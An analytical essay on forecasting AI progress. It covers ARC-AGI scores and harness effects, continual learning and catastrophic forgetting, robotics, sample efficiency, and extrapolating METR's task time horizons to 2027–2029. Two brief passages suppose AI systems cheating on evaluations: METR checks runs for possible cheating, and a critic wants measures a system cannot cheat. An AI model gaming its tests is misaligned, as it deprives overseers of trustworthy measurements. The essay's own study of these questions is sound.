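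In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7 percent within the test's $10,000 computing limit. With 172 times as much computing it scored 87.5 percent. OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles, which probably helped, though the scored puzzles were different. Chollet called the result a surprising and important step, and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated", in a passage reproduced by Willison (2024). Chollet had been right that pretraining alone would not be enough, but OpenAI, which he had criticised, added what was missing to a language model within the year.

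ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles, and o3 scored about 3 percent. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two ordinary people had solved each task. The winning entry in the 2025 public contest reached 24 percent. In December 2026 the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 percent (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*), and three other teams passed 85 percent. Contest entries must run offline on modest hardware, so nobody could win by paying for the largest model.

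*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) illustrates what such progress consists of. Several copies of an open model write and test small programs that transform the grids, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. Frieder pruned the model and stored its numbers at lower precision to fit it onto four small graphics processors. The system scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. Frieder attributes this to many complementary choices in design and training, and nothing in the description resembles a conceptual breakthrough.

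### What the two Astra scores measure

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaced still grids with small games that come without instructions. The score compares the number of moves a player uses on each level with the median for people who completed it. A player scores 100 percent by finishing every level in no more moves than that median.

The best official score was 0.51 percent at launch and 7.78 percent in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September, or 99.9 percent with the adapter. OpenAI had explained the likely cause of such a gap in July, after investigating GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results. The standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part. When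 OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest part instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public practice games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

Comparing the two models under both conditions helps separate the model's contribution from the software's. The figures below are for the hidden games. Nobody ran Sol on these games with its reasoning kept, but Ted Sanders, who co-wrote OpenAI's July post, estimated in kibae's forum thread *GPT-6 Astra* that it would score roughly 30 percent.

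| | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Keeping the reasoning adds about 22 points to Sol's score and 37 to Astra's. Replacing Sol with Astra adds 55 points in the standard set-up and about 70 with the reasoning kept. So the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is at best half right. The harness, which is the software around a model, accounts for Astra's last 37 points, but Sol, the previous model, scored only about 30 with the same kind of software.

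In the standard set-up, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent depending on the effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons, and the highest setting did best. With the adapter, scores at every setting were between 96.7 and 99.9 percent, so extra effort made almost no difference. Much of the effort in the standard set-up seems to have gone into recovering what the model had already worked out. The 99.9 percent run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

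In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models older than Astra write each game's rules as a program, check the program against past moves, and use it to plan. Without changing the models, they reached 99 percent on the public games using two Claude models, and 95 percent using Sol. The public games are easier than the hidden ones, and the team reran its lower-scoring games with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score. Even so, the best official score at the time was below 8 percent, so much of the shortfall probably lay in the software around the models and not in the models.

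In 2026, AI systems became able to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but they still cannot always do so when they keep only their own notes from move to move. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with an adapter and 70.3 percent without one, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2 percent.

ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should succeed under the standard conditions, which also allow like-for-like comparisons between companies. The adapter seems fairer for comparisons with people, because the human testers had no notepad but could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The model's weights do not change in either set-up, so what it learns in a game does not become a lasting skill.

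### Do named limits tend to fall?

Taken at face value, the record supports people who expect limits to be overcome. Seven of the nine limits in the table were at least partly overcome within seven years, and the forecast covers twenty. None of the seven clearly needed an idea as big as deep learning, although training models to reason before answering might count as a smaller one. Each ARC test has also lasted less time than the one before. The first lasted about five years, the second 21 months in the contest, and the third under six months.

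Critics' more specific predictions have also done poorly. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, its designers thought that AI might solve the games but would need many more moves than people. Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Chollet had expected leading models to master the test in about a year, depending on how directly companies targeted it, according to a statement that a commenter quoted in the forum thread. By his estimate, they took about half that time.

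One objection is that passing a test does not prove a system has the capacity being tested. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test whether a system can infer unstated goals. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on it with an adapter, yet Mowshowitz (2026) finds in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty telling what its user wants. The games have fixed goals and rules, whereas a user's wishes are vague and can change halfway through. However, the skills do not seem confined to puzzles. The ARC Prize team argues that the AI proofs of autumn 2026 drew on the same abilities as the games, including planning, memory and exploration.

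Selection is a larger problem for the forecaster, because developers attack the limits that are easy to test. A Winograd sentence or an ARC grid takes almost no effort to score, and anyone can try again the same day. The 2026 ARC contests drew 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries, up from the 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries ARC Prize counted the year before, with nearly $1 million in prizes awarded. Testing a robot arm is slower, because it has to pick up real objects in real time, and the arm breaks. Of the two limits in the table that remain, one is the only limit that needs hardware. This is what we would expect from selection, although the physical world may also be harder.

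A test that is easy to run is not enough for a limit to be overcome quickly. ARC-AGI-1 was public, automatically scored and well known, yet it went unsolved for five years. Selection also affects which tests are used to judge the claims, not only which limits people worked on. Anyone choosing tests for the 2019 claims in 2026 already knows which ones AI has passed, and stricter tests would produce fewer successes. For causal models, for example, a critic might ask AI to predict a new policy's effects correctly instead of succeeding in a small game.

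The list also leaves out limits that nobody had noticed yet, such as fluent false statements, which became a prominent complaint only after models could answer almost any question. AI can therefore overcome most of the obstacles on an old list without having overcome most of the obstacles it faces.

### Where Marcus and Chollet stand now

When AI passes a critic's test, the critic can concede or say that the claim was always about something else. The second response is reasonable if the critic said so beforehand, as ARC Prize did when it launched ARC-AGI-3 and stated that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is broader than any of its tests. ARC Prize now calls Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation and a step change in capability, but not AGI. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in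 early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones.

The series of tests provides evidence over time about whether the gap is closing, although no single test can show that it has closed, because there is always a next one. If designers find it harder and harder to write tasks that ordinary people can do and AI cannot, the gap is shrinking. The move to invention may be a sign of this, since most people would find inventing something new much harder than solving an ARC puzzle.

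GPT-6 Astra wrote compact notes in a kind of algebra, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take in which order. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls this "extraordinarily vindicating", having argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world. But Marcus thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, expects many failures on open-ended real tasks, and denies that the ARC result proves AGI.

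The 2018 critique claimed that intelligence requires manipulating symbols according to rules, and Astra's notes support this. It also claimed that deep learning would need to be combined with separate symbolic machinery to achieve intelligence. If a neural network learned to write and use the notation by itself, that counts against the second claim, and people who favour scaling can also feel vindicated. OpenAI has not published enough about how Astra works to show whether this happened, a lack of detail that Marcus also complains about.

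Marcus has made at least one commitment that is hard to reinterpret. At the end of 2024, he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet about ten tasks. As far as Marcus knew in early September 2026, no AI had done any of them, but that was before the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Written bets like this are better evidence of what each side meant than their later accounts.

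### How much one fallen limit should change the next forecast

A simple model shows how the objections affect the numbers. Suppose a forecaster considers two views equally likely. On the optimistic view, present methods are general, and each named limit has an 80 percent chance of being overcome in the forecast period. On the pessimistic view, every limit is a separate problem with a 30 percent chance. The forecast for any one limit is then 55 percent.

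Now one limit is overcome. This was more likely if the optimistic view is right, so the probability of that view rises from 50 to 73 percent (0.8/(0.8 + 0.3)). The forecast for the next limit rises 11 points to 66 percent (0.73 × 80 + 0.27 × 30).

Selection makes the increase smaller. Suppose that limits with tests that are easy to run have a 60 percent chance of being overcome even on the pessimistic view, and that the next limit has no such test. The probability of the optimistic view then rises only to 57 percent, and the forecast to 59 percent, because a limit with such a test was fairly likely to be overcome on either view.

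Large pretrained models account for most of the seven limits that have been overcome, so the seven are closer to one or two successes counted repeatedly. Treating them as two gives a forecast of 74 percent, or 62 percent after correcting for selection. Multiplying the evidence from all seven as if they were independent would favour the optimistic view by nearly 1,000 to 1.

The forecast for a limit that has survived since 2019 needs a further adjustment. At a steady rate, a limit with an 80 percent chance of being overcome within twenty years has a 57 percent chance of lasting the first seven, while one with a 30 percent chance of being overcome has an 88 percent chance of lasting that long. Survival therefore favours the pessimistic view by about three to two. For robot manipulation, this lowers the range from 62–74 percent to about 57–71 percent. If selection is as strong as assumed here,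 the estimate is not far above the initial 55 percent.

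## Limits that remain in late 2026

Two obstacles from the 2019 list remain: AI still needs very large amounts of data, and robots still struggle with unfamiliar objects. Researchers now add that models do not keep learning after training and are unreliable on projects that take days or weeks. Few people in the field deny any of these four limits, but researchers disagree about what would remove them.

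| Limit | Evidence that it is going | What critics of present methods think it needs | What defenders think it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | An agent fails less and less often on new work over months, with the same model and no loss of older skills | A new learning method, perhaps a conceptual breakthrough | Better engineering, or much more frequent training |
| Physical skill | A robot does ordinary chores in homes it has never seen, at about human speed | A conceptual breakthrough in how machines model the world | Scaling, with far more robot data |
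| Sample efficiency | A system masters a new game or job from as little experience as a person needs | A conceptual breakthrough | Better training methods, or enough data to manage without it |
| Reliability on long tasks | An agent finishes projects lasting weeks with nobody checking its work | Continual learning first | Scaling, training on longer tasks, and engineering |

### Why a model stops learning

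A language model's knowledge is in its weights, which are billions of numbers. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with the desired output and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Training stops before a company releases the model, and conversations don't change the weights. A correction that a user makes in one conversation is therefore lost in the next unless software saves it and shows it to the model again.

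Keeping one set of weights for everybody is much cheaper than giving each person a copy. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, roughly calculates in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast) that a model such as DeepSeek V3 has to work on more than 2,400 pieces of text at once to make full use of its chips. One person with a personal copy might use the hardware 100 times less efficiently. A large company could generate enough traffic to avoid this, and small add-on sets of weights, called adapters, would also cost less if they could hold enough information. *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2025 conference keynote, also raised a safety concern, warning that many methods of aligning models assume a single model that does not change.

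Even with unlimited money, developers would face catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after teaching a small neural network to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2. By the time the network had learned the second set of sums, it could no longer do the first.

A toy network with three weights, a, b and c, shows how training a network on a new question can make its answer to an old one wrong. Each weight starts at 5. The network answers question 1 with a + b, which should be 10, and question 2 with b + c, which should be 4. The first answer is right and the second is 6 too high. Training on question 2 alone lowers b and c by 3 each, since they contribute equally to the error. The network now gets question 2 right, but its answer to question 1 has fallen from 10 to 7. Setting a = 8, b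 = 2 and c = 2 would make both answers right, but training missed that solution because nothing in the new data penalised mistakes on question 1.

Mixing old examples into the new training would have prevented the damage. For a large model, that means keeping a broad sample of the old data and using more compute to train on it again with every update.

Making models larger has not solved the problem. Zhang, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"), reported a debate among three researchers in September 2026. One of them, Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, said that models start to lose general abilities after a few hundred small updates if developers train them to imitate examples. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, changes the weights much less, so it preserves old skills better but adds little new knowledge.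 Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra added that a model stops improving if developers keep training it indefinitely, which is why they eventually start again with a new one.

### Notes, long contexts and frequent retraining

Developers mostly work around the limit. The simplest way is to lengthen the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, because models do learn within a session. *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) describes Patel's experience of writing an essay with a model. The model's first few paragraphs were bad, and Patel rewrote them. Its suggestions then became good, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended.

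Software can carry some information from one session to the next. An agent can write notes for its next session, or a program can search old documents and conversations and add the relevant passages to the context (retrieval). Such records can make a large difference. Keeping the model's reasoning between moves accounted for the last 37 points of GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

Patel doubts that notes are enough. He imagines teaching the saxophone by letting one student try once, sending her away, and giving the next student written advice on what went wrong. No student would play well on the first try, however many came before her. Patel also found that the coding tool Claude Code would undo an improvement he had worked hard for, because its summary of the session had left out the reason for the change.

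The saxophone is a favourable example for Patel's case because much of playing it is physical and hard to put into words. He acknowledges that software engineering is close to the opposite, since nearly everything that matters is already text. Most office jobs fall in between. A new employee could learn a firm's expenses policy from notes, but perhaps not which clients dislike phone calls, unless somebody had written that down.

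Another workaround is to retrain often. O'Neill gave the example of Composer, a model from the coding company Cursor. Every five hours the company tests a new version on its internal benchmarks and releases it only if it is better. According to Zhang, all three researchers expect the interval between new models to shrink from about three months to a week, then a day, and eventually an hour, at which point they would consider continual learning solved.

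That would make the limit mainly an engineering problem, but forgetting gets worse as updates accumulate, and they accumulate sooner on faster schedules. At one update an hour, a model goes through 300 updates in less than two weeks. If it starts to lose older skills at around that point, someone still has to find a way to prevent the loss or keep going back to an earlier version.

### Editing the weights

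In November 2026 several groups tried having a language model choose the changes to the weights. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, described a paper of the same name by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, who gave a model with 27 billion weights a damaged version of itself to repair. Larger models did this better. According to a machine-written summary on SnipVote, the gain was 6.6 percentage points on problems the model had not seen, after a few hours on one graphics processor, and smaller models broke themselves.

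Downes thinks people might one day cite the paper as a major turning point. But repairing a damaged model is an easier goal than learning a job, because we already know that a good setting of the weights exists close by, in the undamaged model.

More practical results come from recommender systems, which choose what to show users of a website. In *Weight Coding* (2026), an AI agent inspected and edited the image-search model of Pinterest, a site where people save pictures. The best edits raised the share of relevant items that the model placed in its top ten by 15 percentage points, using about a quarter of the computing time of a full fine-tuning run, in which developers train a finished model further. In live tests, users saved 8.4 to 10.7 percent more of the pictures that the edited model found.

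*WeightRec* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated updates, which is closer to continual learning. Its agent writes each edit as a small program and keeps it only if it also works on later data. After three rounds, the edited models scored 25 percent higher on a standard measure of ranking quality than models given ordinary additional training. Combining both methods raised the advantage to 28 percent.

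These are real gains, but recommenders are an easy setting. Pinterest's model has 147 million weights, a tiny fraction of a leading language model's, and the agent can use clicks and saves to measure almost immediately whether an edit helped. Three rounds are also far fewer than the few hundred after which O'Neill sees forgetting. It would be more convincing if a language model went through several hundred updates from ordinary work, got better at that work, and scored as well as before on everything else.

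### Whether it needs a new idea

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the field has gone wrong at a more basic level. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he objects to the phrase "continual learning" because all learning in nature is continual. He and his former student Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience instead of from human text. They argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that what the agent has learned will always be approximate and need updating. If they are right, no amount of training before release could be enough. Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

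Sutton nonetheless calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The proposed cure builds on continual backprop, an algorithm that regularly resets a small share of a network's least useful units so that they can learn something new. Sutton's group developed it for a related but different problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn, and it clearly helps with that. It is less clear whether the same ideas will protect what a very large model has already learned, and Oak Lab's target, a mind with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, is far beyond anything demonstrated so far.

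The AI researcher Nathan Lambert takes nearly the opposite view in the newsletter Interconnects, where he treats the missing ability as a problem of building systems, not of learning. On this view, if products store past conversations and connect to a company's files, the model has the context it needs and its weights don't have to change. Dario Amodei also suggested in August 2025 that ideas close to existing ones might suffice, such as training models to learn better from a long context or updating their weights during a session.

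Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel's 2025 essay, thinks machine and human learning differ only in degree. People at work mostly notice when something has gone well or badly and adjust, and reinforcement learning does much the same. Current models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. Greenblatt also thought that ordinary additional training would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody had yet offered it as an easy-to-use product.

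Other researchers are less confident. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that continual learning is important, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that AGI was still a decade away and that the remaining problems were tractable but difficult.

The work-arounds have clearly gone further than the saxophone argument suggests, at least in software. But more than a year after Greenblatt's reply, no widely used product seems to learn a job the way a new employee does, despite obvious demand. That is some evidence that engineering alone is not enough, but not strong evidence for Sutton's view, because cost and caution would also keep companies from letting each customer's model change.

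### Why Patel changed his forecast

In June 2025, Patel argued that this one limit would hold back AI's effect on the economy for years. He wrote that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make many small improvements. He expected that if all AI progress stopped then, less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. His test was whether an AI video editor would, after six months, understand its employer's preferences and audience as well as a human editor would.

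One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, agreed that AI lacked this ability but gave even odds that it would gain it by the end of 2028. That writer expected AI to become very good at programming first and then speed up the search for better learning methods.

Patel took this argument further in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Companies were paying to train models on one skill after another, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argued that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job, and that AGI was not imminent if they weren't. The argument is not decisive, because a company that gave continual learning an even chance of arriving within two years would still pay for Excel training to meet customer demand in the meantime.

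By November 2026 Patel had largely accepted the *AI 2027* reply. Earlier that year he would have said that superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. He thinks AI will equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, then compress a great deal of progress into a single year.

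AI's progress in mathematics did the most to change Patel's mind. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 a model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research suits such systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe produces a better model, which an experiment can measure. He also thinks many advances come from persistently combining known ideas. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told him that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

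Patel still thinks continual learning matters. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published eleven days later, he says that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor" and that current systems are worse than people at almost everything. His 2025 forecast was about how soon human researchers would find a way for models to learn on the job. He now expects AI to find it, so his new forecast is about how soon AI will be good enough at research to do so.

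The forecast therefore depends on whether automated research can solve learning on the job. One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that a system cannot cheat. Patel suggests measures such as how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. Such tests are quick to run but might miss what makes an editor valuable after six months. A real six-month trial would test that directly, but it can give only two results a year. O'Neill raised a related doubt in the September debate, saying that automated research works when someone has set the target, but that the move from training AI on games to training it to predict text changed the target itself.

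Lambert (2026) also expects research to speed up without the result that Patel predicts. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, he says he thinks models will be superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years. That would make it far easier to experiment with model design, but he doesn't think it would make models "dramatically different in nature".

### A test for 2027

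State of AI Report, an annual industry review that grades its own forecasts, offers a more immediate test. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) predicts that an agent will fail half as often on new tasks after a month of working for customers, "without a model upgrade". The forecast does not specify a method, so an agent could meet it by keeping excellent notes, which would fit Lambert's view, or by changing its weights, if the graders do not count that as an upgrade.

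Improvement is harder to detect when an agent's starting failure rate is low. Suppose an agent fails 40 percent of its tasks in the first week and 20 percent after a month. With 100 new tasks each time, the 20-point drop is about three times the standard error, so chance probably doesn't explain it. But if the failure rate falls from 4 to 2 percent, it takes nearly 600 tasks each time for the drop to reach even two standard errors. The tasks must also be equally hard both times, and somebody should check that the agent has not become worse at other work.

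The State of AI Report has graded 69 forecasts since 2018, of which 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 did not. A pass in 2027 would show that agents can learn something useful from a month of work. But an agent that passed could still fall well short of Patel's video editor, because it could halve its errors by learning a few rules about one customer's files and then stop improving.

### Robots, cars and world models

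LeCun bases his argument that language models lack an internal model of the world on how quickly people learn physical skills. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and a ten-year-old can clear a table and load a dishwasher without special training. Carmakers have vast records of human driving, yet no car has learned to drive from 20 hours of practice. LeCun concludes that people know a great deal about how objects move before they start learning such skills, and that this knowledge does not come from text.

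He supports this with a rough calculation. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes pass on about 2 megabytes a second, that comes to 115 trillion bytes, about as much data as the text used to train a large language model in 2024. A person would need many thousands of years to read that text.

His alternative is a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, including the effects of its own actions. It uses a simplified internal description of a scene instead of predicting every detail, such as the movement of each leaf. To choose an action, the system predicts the results of several and picks the one that brings it closest to its goal.

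LeCun and colleagues at Meta tested a version called V-JEPA 2 in 2025, after training it on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of data from robots. In laboratories that were not in its training data, it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere in 65 to 80 percent of attempts. That is impressive for so little robot data, but moving one object is a small part of clearing a table, and a household robot that failed this often would not be much use.

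Self-driving cars have meanwhile weakened one part of the argument, because a forecaster who had taken slow learning as a sign that driverless taxis were far off would have been wrong. The State of AI Report put the self-driving company Waymo's 2019 total at 1.45 million miles. By the middle of 2025, its cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver. They rely on detailed maps, expensive sensors and huge amounts of data, so they do not learn to drive as a teenager does, and they operate only in certain areas.

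Many robot companies also expect performance to improve with scale, so they collect large amounts of demonstration data from many machines and people and train a large network on it. In 2025 the startup Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, although it did not always succeed. Investment in humanoid robots rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to $3 billion in 2025, according to the State of AI Report.

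Human-like performance by robots on ordinary chores is still a prediction. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation of work is 2040, expects that in 2027 AI will control robots that do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. If that happens in ordinary homes, with no remote operator and with a published failure rate, it will be good evidence for scaling. A company's own video of a successful attempt would be much weaker evidence, because viewers cannot tell how many attempts failed.

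### Learning from few examples

Sample efficiency is how much a system learns from each example or attempt. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental. Greenblatt, replying to Patel, estimated that a human lifetime of thinking takes perhaps 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and that companies would soon use 10²⁷ to train one model, over 3,000 times as many. A machine that learned as much from each lesson as a person does, with the same computing per lesson, could therefore be vastly more capable than any human.

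The comparison looks different if it covers only learning a new task. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI forecasting, compares Anthropic's Fable, which finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, with a typical ten-year-old. A common but very uncertain estimate is that a child's brain performs around 10¹⁵ operations a second. A leading model performs perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ for each token, so it would have to process about 2,500 tokens a second to use as much computing as the child. On that basis, the blog judges Fable significantly more efficient at learning the game.

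This comparison leaves out what each player knew beforehand. Fable's training data probably included a lot of writing about Pokémon, whereas a child may not have read any. Newer games are a fairer test. In one project with software built specially for Slay the Spire 2, AI agents won six of ten games at the basic difficulty but none of the 21 games they played two levels higher. A top player with 50 hours of practice would do much better.

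Present methods may succeed without closing this gap. Greenblatt expects companies to compensate by creating huge numbers of practice problems and by training a skill once and then using it in millions of copies. That works when the same skill is useful to many customers, but it helps much less with knowledge that only one firm has. An agent that needs 10,000 examples of an employer's preferences will never get them, so sample efficiency and continual learning are hard to separate.

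### Reliability on long tasks

Small error rates add up over a long project. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and one mistake ruins the result, it succeeds at a 100-step task only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. If the agent with the 99 percent rate caught and repaired half its errors, it would succeed about 61 percent of the time.

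This is why people who favour scaling expect the limit to shrink without new ideas. Better models make fewer mistakes and catch more of the ones they make, and developers can train them on longer tasks. Patel argued in 2025 that such training would be slow, since an agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts by email.

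In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, said that each new model amazes people but "starts to feel dumb" after a month or so of use. Its weakest abilities, such as judgment and checking its own work, hold back the rest. Some of that may be a failure of continual learning, since a person who had made the same mistake three times would usually stop making it.

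Planned Obsolescence uses two everyday projects as tests. In January 2026 its author gave an 80 percent chance that by the end of the year AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including the invitations, food and budget. By August it was unclear whether any AI had done so. AI still clearly could not organise a wedding for 100 guests, to which the author had given a 20 percent chance. Couples would pay for such a service, and current models can easily do the individual jobs, from emailing caterers to keeping a seating plan. The hard part is doing all of them for months without a serious mistake.

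## Extending measured trends

Of the four limits that remain, only reliability on long tasks has been measured for long enough to plot, so it is a natural candidate for trend extrapolation, the most common way to predict a date from past progress. The forecaster chooses a measure, fits a curve to past results, and extends it to find when it reaches the level that would count as overcoming the limit. Fitting the curve is easy, and most mistakes come from the choice of measure or from assuming that whatever drove past progress will continue.

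### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that an AI completes with a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The AI usually works several times faster than the person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of 2 and 8 hours is 4, so a very slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average.) The AI then attempts each task six times. Software marks the results, and people check any run in which the AI may have cheated. Finally,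 METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (L/h)^b)

where L is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds 80 percent of the time on 3-hour tasks and 20 percent of the time on 48-hour tasks.

The curve averages over very different tasks. GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it succeeded about half the time, was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks near that length, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks also come with clear instructions, and the people METR times are new to them. A two-hour task is therefore one that would take a new freelancer two hours, and somebody who knew the project might need much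 less time.

### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon grows at a steady rate, then after t months it will be

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

where h₀ is the horizon today and d is the doubling time in months. METR's first estimate of d was about seven months. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the estimate for the whole period since 2019 was 196 days, but for the period since 2023 it was 131 days, or 4.3 months. With the old tasks, the figure since 2023 had been 165 days, so a change of tasks was enough to make recent progress look about a quarter faster.

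In May 2026 the longest time horizon at 80 percent success was 3.1 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 54 times as long, or 5.75 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 4 months, it will reach a working month in 23 months, in April 2028. If it doubles every 7 months, that will take 40 months, until September 2029.

In November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If this is METR's usual 50 percent horizon, a working month is 2.1 doublings away, which means April 2027, counting from Astra's release in September 2026. For 80 percent success, the formula with b = 1 gives a horizon of 10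 hours instead of 40, which moves the date to November 2027.

The starting value is uncertain. METR warned that its earlier tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about four months of growth at the newest rate. The doubling time matters more, and it changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

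So far, extrapolations like these have tended to underestimate progress. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up. Cotra gave only a 20 percent chance that the horizon would exceed 40 hours, about a working week. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a larger miss, on problems that models must answer without writing down any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra's horizon is probably already between 15 and 40 minutes.

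### Clean tasks and real work

The main objection to these dates is that METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these tasks with figures on AI's performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The comparison implies horizons at 80 percent success of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. For the same models, benchmark scores would have suggested horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

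Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them. The agents did well at checking on training runs but failed three-quarters of complex coding tasks related to running models. OpenAI published its figures in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

Length does not seem to be the main problem, since success only falls from 80 to 46 percent as tasks become 15 times as long, from 12 minutes to about 3 hours. Many of the failures must have other causes, such as vague requests or tasks that nobody could have completed. An 80 percent horizon is very sensitive to such cases. If 15 percent of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. Naam's ratios therefore probably overstate how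 much worse AI is at long real-world tasks, although the cause of the failures may not matter to a manager whose agent fails that often.

The table shows when AI would reach a working month from each starting point.

| Starting point in autumn 2026 | Doublings needed | If d is 3.6 months | If d is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success (40 hours) | 2.1 | April 2027 | November 2027 |
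| METR's tasks, 80% success (10 hours, estimated) | 4.1 | November 2027 | January 2029 |
| Work inside OpenAI, 80% success (12 minutes) | 9.7 | Autumn 2029 | Mid-2032 |

Over twenty years, even the lowest starting point makes little difference. The horizon inside OpenAI would fall short of a working month in late 2046 only if it took more than two years to double. Naam reports that the horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, but four months is a short period for estimating a rate.

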